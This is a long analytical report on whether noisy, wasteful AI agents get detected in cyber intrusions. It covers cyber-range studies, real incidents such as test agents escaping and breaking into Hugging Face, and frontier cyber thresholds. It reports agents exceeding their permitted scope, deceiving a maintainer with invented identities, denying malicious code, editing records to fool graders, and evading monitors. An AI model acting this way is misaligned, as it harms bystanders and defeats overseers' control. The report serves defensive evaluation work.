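The military network is a better example of detection leading to a response. The attacker's scans helped set off 4,157 alerts, and a defender running on Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the intrusion after 32 minutes (Schwartau's D) and blocked the attacker 16 minutes later (R). The attacker then spent about six hours trying unsuccessfully to get around the block. With no defender, it had needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take the network, so P was far longer than D + R.

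The smaller model also lost no machines on this network, even though it set up firewall rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute that result mainly to strong passwords and other hardening already in place, so the better defender's quick response may have been unnecessary.

### Twenty more runs on the same two networks

In June, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) reused the company and military networks in *Synthetic APTs*. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to imitate one of five state-linked hacking groups. The defender was either Claude Opus 4.6 or Alias Robotics' smaller model. The defender again had a 30-minute head start, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours. All ten runs on the company network ended in compromise, and all ten on the military network ended in defence or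 stalemate.

The division between compromised and defended runs is slightly unclear because two runs fit neither definition. The researchers defined compromise as control of the organisation's central account system or of at least three machines, and a successful defence as the loss of at most one machine. They counted one run on the company network as a compromise although the attacker ended up with only two firewalls. They counted one run on the military network as defended although it ended with two machines lost after the defender's session had finished.

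The networks differed in layout and passwords. On the company network, several firewalls and security tools still had their factory passwords, other passwords were reused, and an intruder could move fairly easily between machines. In the April study, the attacker took over the undefended network in about four hours without exploiting any software flaws. The military network belonged to two organisations behind separate firewalls, with strong passwords and limits on repeated logins.

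The June study included no undefended runs. In April, the attacker's first session on the undefended military network had lasted about four hours and taken only three firewalls. An attacker limited to five and a half hours would probably have failed to conquer that network even unopposed. The ten successful defences are therefore little evidence of how much the defenders contributed. Balassone and colleagues themselves conclude that network layout was the main cause.

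They also call detection time "a poor predictor of outcome". On the company network, defenders noticed seven of the ten attackers, taking between 8 minutes and about 2 hours. The attacker they noticed fastest went on to take all 12 machines. In one run on the military network, the attacker made more than 80,000 password guesses without the defender noticing, but still took nothing. A single success rate would not show how noisy an attacker was, whether the defender noticed, or whether the response worked.

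Some results do support the view that noisy agents are easier to detect. The usual triggers for detection were network scans and repeated failed logins, and an agent produces many of both when it searches without a clear lead. None of the attackers used conventional evasion methods, even when they imitated groups known for stealth. A quieter attacker might have avoided or delayed detection, but the researchers did not instruct the attackers to act stealthily, leaving that for future work.

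In eight of the ten runs on the company network, the attacker used unchanged default passwords to take over the defenders' tool for managing machines. Commands sent through this trusted tool looked like ordinary administration, so an agent using it can go unnoticed even if it takes unnecessary steps.

Changing passwords before the attack helped more than detecting it quickly. The company network lost an average of 4.6 machines when Claude Opus 4.6 defended it, and 9.8 when the defender was the smaller model, which usually left the default passwords on security tools unchanged. This kind of hardening hinders efficient agents as well as wasteful ones.

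The paper declares no competing interests, although most of its authors work for Alias Robotics and another works for the company that supplied the ranges. The company's promotional page claims total prevention in "multiple military-grade configurations", but the April study had only one military scenario, which two models each defended once. The researchers published results unfavourable to their own model, and the promotional page describes one of the failed defences. The two networks are not public, so outsiders would struggle to repeat the experiments.

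### An endpoint product that changed between tests

In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) tested a commercial product, Microsoft Defender XDR, on eight machines against NodeZero, an automated penetration tester sold by the researchers' employer, Horizon3.ai. They ran 20 attacks over nine days in May 2026. Between attacks, AI agents adjusted some of Defender's protection rules, while Defender's own automatic response stayed on. The researchers leave open whether the results apply to attackers driven by language models.

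After the first changes to the rules, the researchers recorded 4,758 blocks. The product's automatic decisions to restrict user accounts produced about 99 per cent of them, and the rules chosen by the AI agents produced the rest. An evaluator who saw only the total would have credited the agents with blocks that the product made by itself.

The product detected much more than it stopped. In the four baseline attacks, 96 to 100 per cent of the events in the combined attack and defence records were marked as detected, and at most about 3 per cent as prevented. The researchers matched attack steps to the product's records by machine and time, so some of the matches may have been coincidental. The gap is still large enough to show that detection and prevention should be measured separately.

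The product's behaviour also changed between attacks on the same machines with the same settings. It recorded 111 automatic blocks in a baseline attack on 18 May and 991 in another on 20 May. It had also begun to use kinds of block that were absent from the earlier records. Nearly all the account restrictions applied to the account NodeZero had used to get in, so an attack that began from another account might have produced different results.

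Earlier attacks could also affect later ones. Unresolved alerts built up until the product treated the machines as high-risk and stopped several attacks so early that they yielded almost no data. The researchers had to clear the alerts and reconnect isolated machines between tests. This suggests that d in the retry formula can be above zero, because traces from one attempt made the next one harder. Also, two agents tested one after the other may not face the same defender, even with identical settings.

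The number of alerts is also an unreliable measure of noise, because it could miss much of a wasteful agent's activity and include ordinary activity. For some rules, the product reports each process only once an hour, so a hundred repeated actions could appear as one event. One rule against password theft fired 55 times, mostly on ordinary Windows activity. Two of the 15 interventions visible in NodeZero's records had no matching block in the product's data.

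As on Zero Energy, there was no security team to investigate. The study measured detection and automatic response. A human team might have stopped some attacks sooner or misread some alerts.

### Two monitors in AISI's cloud

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a copy of the institute's research platform. The copy contained no real data but had the same monitoring and defences as the live system. The hypothetical intruder had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data or steal credentials. In some tests an AI agent worked alone, and in others a security researcher approved each action.

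Both methods found a serious error in how the system kept its users apart. An agent had to chain five steps to exploit it, and could then reach other users' work and data. One model found this attack for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the attack but thought routine review would probably have missed it.

A basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced monitor, which scanned the cloud system and had sensors on individual machines, identified some of the aggressive behaviour as unusual. It flagged unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to take on other credentials.

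Only one of the two monitors covering the exercise raised an alert, so the chance of detection depended on the monitor as well as the agent. The repeated credential attempts also fit the idea that failed actions expose an intruder. But AISI doesn't report the number of alerts, the detection times or any response. It also doesn't say whether the flagged attempts were part of the five-step route or a detour, so the exercise can't show how much a more direct agent would have reduced its risk of detection.

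### No comparison of routes alone

None of these studies varied how inefficient the agent was while keeping everything else the same, so none of them tested whether inefficiency gets an agent caught.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Noise | Detection | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *StealthBench* | Models and tasks | Judged from logs | Not measured | Not measured |
| Caldwell and colleagues | Models acting as judges | Judged from logs | Not measured | Not measured |
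| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | Networks with and without defenders | Alerts counted in some runs | Measured in some runs | Measured |
| Balassone and colleagues | Imitated groups, defenders and networks | Triggers recorded | Timed | Measured |
| Prinos and Brush | Protection rules and the models that chose them | Events counted | Measured | Automatic only |
| AISI | Models and methods of attack | Not counted | Described without numbers | Not reported |

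Models that differ in efficiency usually differ in other ways too. A weaker model may take more detours and also choose noisier actions, so if it were detected, that wouldn't show that the detours were the cause. Noisy actions also aren't always detours. On the military network, the attacker's main attempt to get in was guessing passwords. This was wasted effort only in hindsight, and a more disciplined agent might still have tried it.

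These studies therefore can't settle the dispute. They support parts of the argument against noisy agents, since scans and failed logins did lead to detection, but they don't show how much an agent would gain by halving its wasted actions. The defenders' losses on the company network don't show that efficiency is unimportant either. Those defenders had left factory passwords in place and some never noticed the intruder, so a quieter agent had little room to do better.

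Researchers could run a cleaner experiment by removing the wasted actions from the log of one successful run, then replaying the full and shortened versions against the same monitors. They would need to reset the network each time and randomize the order, so that changes in a product like the one Prinos and Brush tested didn't affect one version more than the other. A replay can't adapt once a defender intervenes, so this would measure how much noise each version makes and when it is first detected better than whether it eventually succeeds.

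Balassone and colleagues ran each combination of imitated group, defender and network once. Measuring the effect on success would take live agents and many more runs. Suppose a quiet agent succeeds 92 per cent of the time and a wasteful one 62 per cent, as in the earlier example where half the targets respond. A researcher would need about 30 runs of each agent for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

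## What real intrusions by AI agents show

Real intrusions can test claims about detection that most cyber ranges can't, because real networks have staff, monitoring products and alerts that may not reach anyone. Few published cases are detailed enough for this. In most of those that are, AI agents acted conspicuously and somebody noticed them, but only after the agents had taken at least some of what they were looking for.

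| Case | How wasteful or noisy | Who noticed | How long it took | Goal reached by then? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign against about 30 organisations, 2025 | Several operations a second at its peak, and many false claims of success | Anthropic, the model's developer; unknown whether any victim did | Unknown | Yes, for some targets |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | About 17,600 recovered actions; share wasted unknown | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Probably about two days or more for Hugging Face, and eight for OpenAI | Yes |
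| Breaches of three organisations by Anthropic's models during tests, from April 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Agents in an AISI test, 25–28 July 2026 | 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs | AISI, which ran the test, and outsiders who saw the malicious code | Up to three days for AISI | No |
| Criminal intrusions with the ARTEX program, since August 2026 | Noisy, according to the FBI; amount unknown | Mostly unknown | Unknown | Yes, in at least one campaign |

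### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw. Agents in these tests escaped onto the internet, guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might store the answers, and broke in to look for them. Breached.Company counts four independent accounts of the attack, which agree on the forensic evidence. They come from OpenAI, Hugging Face, the maker of the software through which the agents escaped, and a joint investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI.

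*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 recovered actions. According to the daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 28 per cent of them took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had run a command on any of the company's servers, so the total doesn't measure the noise in its network. As on Zero Energy, there is also no known shortest route to compare the total with.

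The agents were sometimes fairly discreet. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent was mapping what it could do and acting somewhat cautiously. OpenAI reports that one agent confirmed it could run a command on a Hugging Face server but didn't run it. The agents later sent instructions to the captured servers through a public dataset on Hugging Face's site, where the traffic may have looked ordinary.

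The agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server on Saturday 11 July. They gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers in under 13 hours, and on Sunday they downloaded private files belonging to another security test. OpenAI concludes that they achieved their objectives. If they had worked at half the speed, they would still have had that access by about the end of Sunday.

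Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so probably on Monday at the earliest. A language model that sorts the company's security alerts had connected several signals. A quieter intrusion would have produced fewer signals, which supports the argument that noise makes agents easier to detect, but Hugging Face detected this one too late to protect the data. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. This change suggests that the weekend may have delayed its response, as in Schwartau's example of an alert that waits from Friday evening until Monday.

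The number of actions also made the investigation harder, because Hugging Face had to separate the ones that did damage from what it calls decoy activity. It used AI agents to do this and estimates that they did in hours what would usually take days. Irrelevant actions can therefore help an intruder even after it is detected, if the defenders have to read through them to find out what it took.

### Warnings that did not stop the agents

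OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents that were checking many machines for open services. OpenAI says staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and decided the test could continue.

A week later the agents used a shared software store so heavily that it stopped working. Investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of the store. The investigators took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet.

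Here, heavy activity did expose the agents, which fits the case against noisy agents. But the responders closed one route and let the tests resume. They did not yet understand the importance of the messages the agents were leaving each other in the store. Detection raises the chance that a failure ends the campaign (d in the retry formula) only if the defenders know what to remove.

OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, six days after the last recovered action in the Hugging Face attack, and concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network. OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), that was how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible for the attack.

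The outside investigation can't show how well OpenAI handled these warnings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, at OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood covered only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the June alert, the crash and the 19 July alert.

### Detours that reached bystanders

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges with internet access and without the developers' cyber safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in a single run.

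In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent had mistaken two unconnected developers for targets because of coincidental matches in the names it was searching for.

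This whole episode would count as waste on an attack graph of the range, even though it was the most dangerous thing the agent did. The attack on Hugging Face was also a detour from the task OpenAI had set, which was to exploit a flaw in a given program.

Neither view of path efficiency accounts for this kind of harm. An evaluator who counts only successes on the range would record a failure, and one who treats detours as a weakness might consider the agent less dangerous because of them. But when an agent acts without permission, detours may take it into systems that nobody chose as a target.

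AISI noticed the agents because one of them used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to get around restrictions on GitHub. The Tor traffic stood out on AISI's network. An action that hides an agent from one observer can therefore expose it to another, so a single noise score for that action would be misleading.

AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert, which concerned one test machine, and then reviewed the records of all 122 runs for similar behaviour. But the unauthorised behaviour had begun up to three days before the alert, and AISI's monitoring was not designed to track tests as they ran. An agent can evidently misbehave for some time without doing anything that a general-purpose monitor detects.

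The outsiders protected the project by refusing the agent's proposed code, but only AISI could end the run. When another GitHub user called the code malicious, the agent denied it and replaced the harmful part with a new version, according to iTnews. It also considered starting again under a new identity.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into real organisations during its own misconfigured cyber tests, which went back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A malicious software package made by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The disclosure came at least three months after the earliest test, but this doesn't show how long the breaches went unnoticed, because Anthropic may have discovered them well before disclosing them.

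### Failed attempts that helped later ones

The retry formula assumes that a failed run leaves the attacker no better off than before. In two of these incidents, agents passed on what they had learned. OpenAI's agents posted stolen credentials and working techniques where agents in other runs could read them. On 19 July, agents using a different model found a stolen signing key and related code that earlier agents had left behind, and OpenAI reports that they used them to regain administrator access. In AISI's test, one agent published the login for its GitHub account with instructions for other agents, and later agents used them.

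Suppose a first run has a 10 per cent chance of success and every failure adds 10 percentage points for the next. Over five runs, the chance of at least one success is 85 per cent, compared with 41 per cent if each failure teaches the attacker nothing. If one failure in five also ends the campaign, the figures fall to 55 and 29 per cent. (All these values are invented.)

When agents leave notes for later agents, waste is harder to judge from one run. An action that didn't help one agent may have provided a password for the next. The notes also strengthen the view that only success and cost matter, because a cheap agent that fails but leaves good notes makes the next attempt more likely to work. But notes left inside a defender's network are also traces, and OpenAI removed 311 storage areas once it understood that agents had used them for messages.

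### A campaign that the developer detected

The spying campaign that Anthropic discovered in mid-September 2025 is the best-documented case in which people deliberately used an AI agent to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into "a handful" of them. Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps.

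The agent was fast but unreliable. At its peak it made thousands of requests, at several operations a second. It also reported obtaining login details that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. People had to check its results, which slowed the campaign, according to Irregular. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, the agent worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its plan. On those figures, the delay was small compared with the labour the group saved.

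Anthropic noticed the campaign because requests to Claude passed through its systems. The operators had claimed to work for legitimate security companies, which kept the campaign hidden until its sustained activity exposed them. This directly supports the view that a long run is risky for the attacker, since an agent that needed fewer requests might have stayed below Anthropic's detection threshold for longer.

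Anthropic detected the group too late for some victims. It found evidence that in some intrusions the group had already collected the intelligence it wanted and passed its access to other teams. Over the next ten days, Anthropic closed accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. Closing an account stops the agent, but only the victim can remove access that someone else already holds.

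Anthropic doesn't give a start date for the campaign, so D, the time to detection, is unknown. Its account also doesn't establish whether any target noticed the agent before Anthropic did. The number of requests to the model is a poor substitute for this information, because an agent can send many requests while analysing stolen files, without touching the victim's network.

### Criminal use in late 2026

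ARTEX, a free program released in July 2026 for authorised security tests, connects language models to attack tools and lets several agents share the work. In November the FBI warned that criminals and other attackers had used it since at least August. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that its noisy traffic may set off alerts, but that its speed leaves defenders little time to respond. In some intrusions, the attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation.

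At that speed, an attacker would finish well within the eight-hour response time in the earlier example, but a team that responds in 20 minutes could still act on an alert two and a half hours into the attack. The FBI's figure describes only some of the intrusions, and an attacker with privileged access may still need time to find and copy data.

Attackers did serious damage in at least one ARTEX campaign, stealing personal information about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The damage in the FBI's other main example, a compromise of a backup service, is less clear. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* explains that the figure of more than 2,250 customer systems counts attempts to sign in, although news reports said the attackers had gained access to those systems. Amazon recorded ARTEX agents on decoy systems but could not verify the successes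 they claimed elsewhere. An agent's own report of success is weak evidence, given how often Claude exaggerated in the GTG-1002 campaign.

The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that in the largest campaign Amazon saw, the agents stole access keys for commercial AI models, and the attackers used those keys to pay for further searches. An attacker who pays with stolen keys loses little when an inefficient run wastes tokens. If the provider closes an account, its rightful owner bears most of the loss, although the attacker must then find another key.

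When Martin wrote in September 2026, observers had not yet seen a rise in attacks, but one may since have begun. Britain's NCSC reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks starting that month. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* adds that, according to the NCSC, the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and gained no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked, but their attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper. This fits the view that an agent can be dangerous without being elegant, though some of the rise may reflect better recognition of AI-assisted attacks.

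The cyberattack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions is not yet evidence for either view. It was detected on the night of 26 November 2026, and the department took several services offline as a precaution, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). Pension and benefit payments continued, and the department had found no evidence that personal data had been stolen. Four days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the attack appeared to have been enabled by AI. The government has not identified the tools or the attackers, and investigators have not established when the intrusion began or whether an agent directed it.

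The FBI's Countershift, which began on 30 November, is a 90-day programme to help organisations defend themselves, so it is not an example of a real intrusion. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks* lists "Defend at machine speed" among the programme's six priorities, which reflects the FBI's concern about how little time defenders have.

### What an independent attacker would not face

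Several of these detections depended on someone who had control over the agent. Anthropic could inspect GTG-1002's requests, and OpenAI and AISI could monitor the networks their agents ran on. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on their own machines avoids both kinds of monitoring.

The FBI found that attackers using ARTEX preferred models from DeepSeek's Flash family, which were capable and cheap and did not visibly refuse when users described the work as security testing. Some of these attackers probably rented the models through a provider that could still inspect their requests. But attackers can easily change models. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes an attacker who gave up on a restricted model and moved to an uncensored one, which completed the task. Irregular points out that an attacker can also divide the work among several providers, so that each sees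 only a small part of the campaign.

Victims can still detect an intrusion, whichever model the attacker uses. Hugging Face eventually detected its intruders, probably after they had taken private files. The GitHub maintainer acted in time because the attack needed the maintainer's approval to succeed. An attack that needs the victim's approval is easier to stop than one that doesn't, so we can learn little from this case about intruders who work unseen inside a network.

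For an evaluator, who raises an alert therefore matters as much as when they raise it. If an agent sends thousands of unnecessary requests, its developer may catch it easily while its victim struggles to.

### Intrusions missing from the record

Somebody noticed nearly every agent in these cases, but that doesn't mean defenders usually notice AI agents, because people can report only the intrusions they know about. Suppose 100 agents break into 100 companies, and the victims detect 60 per cent of the 50 noisy agents but only 10 per cent of the 50 quiet ones. The public record would then contain 30 noisy agents and 5 quiet ones, and would omit the other 65. A reader might conclude that six out of seven AI agents are noisy, when the true share is half.

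Victims may also detect an intruder without recognising it as an AI agent. Hugging Face suspected an agent because of the scale and pattern of the activity, but it still didn't know which model was responsible when it disclosed the attack. A slower agent that imitated an employee could appear in the records as a human intruder.

The bias can also work in the other direction, because a company that expels a clumsy agent after ten minutes has little reason to publish a report and may never learn that the intruder was an AI. Published cases therefore probably include too many late detections. None of these incidents clearly shows a victim detecting an agent by its wasted actions and stopping it before it reached its goal, but such incidents would be among the least likely to become public.

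The agents that strayed from tests are also an unusual sample because, as in *StealthBench*, nobody had told them to be stealthy. Some still concealed parts of what they did. The agent in AISI's test edited its earlier messages to look harmless. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their records to fool automatic graders, but found little evidence that they were trying to deceive human reviewers.

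The tests may also have made the agents more wasteful than criminals' agents would be. An internal research model trained to be highly persistent carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI allowed some agents far more reasoning than its public products do. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those may have been impossible. These 198 tasks were 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their shared messages. An agent with an achievable goal might have stopped much sooner and made less noise.

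Searching old records reduces part of the bias, because it can uncover behaviour that never caused an alert. By the time iTnews reported on the incident, AISI had scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour. Such a search requires access to the agents' logs. When criminals use their own machines, investigators usually have only what the victim's sensors recorded, which is least complete for the stealthiest intruders.

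## Which measurements should inform a threshold verdict

A developer deciding whether a model has reached a danger threshold has to start from the threshold's wording, which determines which test results count. OpenAI's two cyber thresholds concern what a model can do to hardened targets. Neither mentions detection, so a model can meet them with a long, easily detected attack. Anyone estimating how much harm the model would do in practice still needs tests against defenders, because defenders protect some of the most valuable targets. But an inefficient run is a poor reason to conclude that a model falls short of a threshold.

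### What the thresholds require

OpenAI rates a model High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that would be useful in a real operation.

There are also two ways to reach Critical. A model with tools but no human help can find zero-day flaws (flaws the software's maker doesn't know about) in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits of all severity levels. Or, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from start to finish.

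Neither threshold specifies what an attack may cost, but under the framework OpenAI tracks a type of risk only if existing tools could not already produce the same outcome at the same scale, by the same kind of attacker or "for that cost". Cost also matters indirectly for High, because expense is one thing that stops attackers from scaling up.

Neither threshold mentions stealth, so a model could meet either one without being able to hide from its victims. The framework does mention stealth elsewhere. Its entry on nuclear threats refers to an attacker "remaining undetected", and its description of the risks at the High level says that a model able to get past OpenAI's own monitoring could leave the company unable to track every other risk.

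TechInformed reports another OpenAI description of the High threshold, in which the model either develops remote exploits against "well-defended systems" or gives meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into company or industrial networks. Testing the second ability would require a monitored range, which an evaluator following the framework would not need. The framework governs OpenAI's decisions, so its wording should take priority. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, criticizes the High threshold as vague and the Critical one as extremely high. It also objects that models could greatly strengthen human attackers well before they automate anything.

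The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set no formal cyber threshold and listed cyber operations as a capability to keep investigating. They did mention stealth, giving extensive, hard-to-detect network intrusion as an example. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework set a single cyber level, reached when a model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. An earlier version that year used attackers' costs instead, requiring the model to cut the resources needed for such attacks at least tenfold. Both companies revise these policies, so this comparison applies only to those versions.

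| Threshold | Cost | Hardened targets | Detection or stealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Indirectly, through scaling | Yes, for whole operations | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not mentioned | Yes, in both conditions | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic, 2025 (no formal threshold) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Hard-to-detect intrusions |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Only through expected harm |

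Google DeepMind's wording implicitly covers detection, because defenders reduce the expected harm when they stop some attacks. OpenAI's wording may change. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company said it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework, but two weeks later it still applied the existing wording to Astra.

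### The evidence for rating GPT-6 Astra Critical

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company could not rule out Critical. It cited internal tests and expert assessments but gave no results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets out the evidence for the September verdict. Most of that evidence concerns finding and exploiting software flaws, which is the first of the two Critical conditions.

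On ExploitBench, a test with 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, Astra scored 100 per cent. OpenAI suspects that memory inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit its assigned flaw and instead exploited a different published one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. On that test, Astra took control of the software far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, used far fewer tokens, and found two previously unknown flaws. In another internal test, where all but one of the 22 flaws were zero-days, Astra solved 10 challenges and Sol solved one.

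The tests that come closest to the threshold's wording used a real browser and a real operating system. Astra received a goal, the source code, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents (helper agents it could direct). Human experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts found that the test copy lacked some of the released browser's protections and asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary account to full control within 12 hours.

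OpenAI notes that a human researcher working with an agent normally keeps it from following dead ends. OpenAI deliberately withheld that help in these tests, so wasted effort counted against Astra only if it prevented success altogether. This way of scoring suits the first Critical condition because an agent developing an exploit works on a copy of the software, on a machine the attacker controls, and can fail thousands of times without any victim noticing. The attack creates detectable activity on the victim's network only when someone uses the exploit there.

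The evidence for "many" hardened systems is thinner. OpenAI's expert tests covered one browser and one operating system. Irregular found further zero-days with Astra, including in database software and on a mobile device, but reported no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In one of its browser tests, the protection that isolates web content was switched off, and Astra's exploit alone would not have fully compromised a browser with ordinary settings. The threshold doesn't define "hardened", and Irregular may have meant something stricter by it than OpenAI did. OpenAI describes its verdicts as holistic judgements based on all the available evidence.

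OpenAI had less evidence in September for the second condition, a whole attack on a hardened target. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of ten long attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59 per cent and Sol's was 27 per cent. AISI's results on Zero Energy fit this condition better, because the agents received only a goal and had no planted route, but AISI published them three months after the verdict. None of this evidence includes a success against people or systems that responded during the attack, though the condition's wording doesn't require one.

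### Adding up harm across watched and unwatched targets

Evaluators can meet the wording of a threshold without learning how much harm to expect. To estimate that, they can divide targets into kinds and add up

expected harm per attack = sum of (share of attacks × chance of success × harm if successful)

An invented example shows how the two views of path efficiency fit into this sum. Nine in ten attacks are on unmonitored networks, where the agent succeeds 60 per cent of the time and each success does 1 unit of harm. The tenth is on a defended network, where each success does 20 units of harm. A noisy agent succeeds there 5 per cent of the time and a quiet one 50 per cent.

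| Targets | Share | Success | Harm | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwatched, either agent | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Defended, noisy agent | 0.1 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.10 |
| Defended, quiet agent | 0.1 | 0.5 | 20 | 1.00 |

The noisy agent's total is 0.64 and the quiet agent's is 1.54. The noisy agent is already dangerous, mostly because of the unwatched networks, and learning to be quiet makes it 2.4 times as harmful.

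Whether an evaluator needs to test against defenders depends on the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the agent crosses it on the unwatched networks alone. If it is 1, the agent must also succeed against more than 23 per cent of the defended networks, which an evaluator can't measure on a range without defenders.

The answer also depends on how much harm an attack on a defended network does. If a success there did 2 units of harm instead of 20, quietness would raise the total only from 0.55 to 0.64. Two people may therefore disagree about the importance of stealth because they disagree about what the defended networks contain.

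Price affects the number of attacks. With these figures, the noisy agent would do as much harm as the quiet one if it made 2.4 times as many attacks. On Zero Energy, the same money would pay for about 2.6 times as many runs with GPT-6.2 Astra as with GPT-6 Astra. If money limits attackers, a price drop of that size would increase harm slightly more than the improvement in stealth would.

The shares in the sum are shares of attacks, so they depend on which targets attackers choose. The noisy agent does an average of 1 unit of harm per attack on a defended network, compared with 0.6 on an unwatched one. An attacker who wanted to cause as much damage as possible and didn't mind failing 19 times in 20 would already choose the defended networks, but a thief who loses accounts and tools with each failure probably wouldn't.

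### Why waste can't rule out danger

Taking over a hardened network can show that a model meets a threshold for undefended targets, even if the agent takes a wasteful route. Wasted actions alone can't show that a model falls short, because the agent may do better with clearer instructions or improved software around it, or the developer may release a better model.

Under its testing rules, OpenAI tests models at their strongest settings, with almost no refusals and the best available supporting software, and still treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". AISI also treats its Zero Energy results as a lower bound.

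Measurements of wasted time or tokens can also go out of date quickly as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, had a median time on Zero Energy 64 per cent shorter than that of GPT-6 Astra, released about ten weeks earlier. In a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2 per cent of the challenges within four attempts. OpenAI reports that it used about a quarter as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 68.7 per cent. Neither result measures how much noise an agent makes.

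The prospect of a better model is the weakest part of the argument, however. A threshold verdict concerns one model, and OpenAI assesses new ones separately, including minor updates that turn out to be much more capable. A possible improvement in the next model is a reason to prepare safeguards early, but not to call the present model Critical. Better instructions and software are more relevant to the verdict because users can apply them to the same model after its release. If the model is open-weight, users can also retrain it, and the developer can't withdraw it.

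Some weaknesses also persist as models improve. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, average success rose from 85 to 100 per cent on Irregular's short exploitation tasks and from 94 to 100 per cent on its simulated network attacks, but the two models scored 51 and 52 per cent on its evasion tasks. The evidence is limited, with only 22 tasks across all three categories, but it suggests that an agent can get better at breaking in without getting better at hiding.

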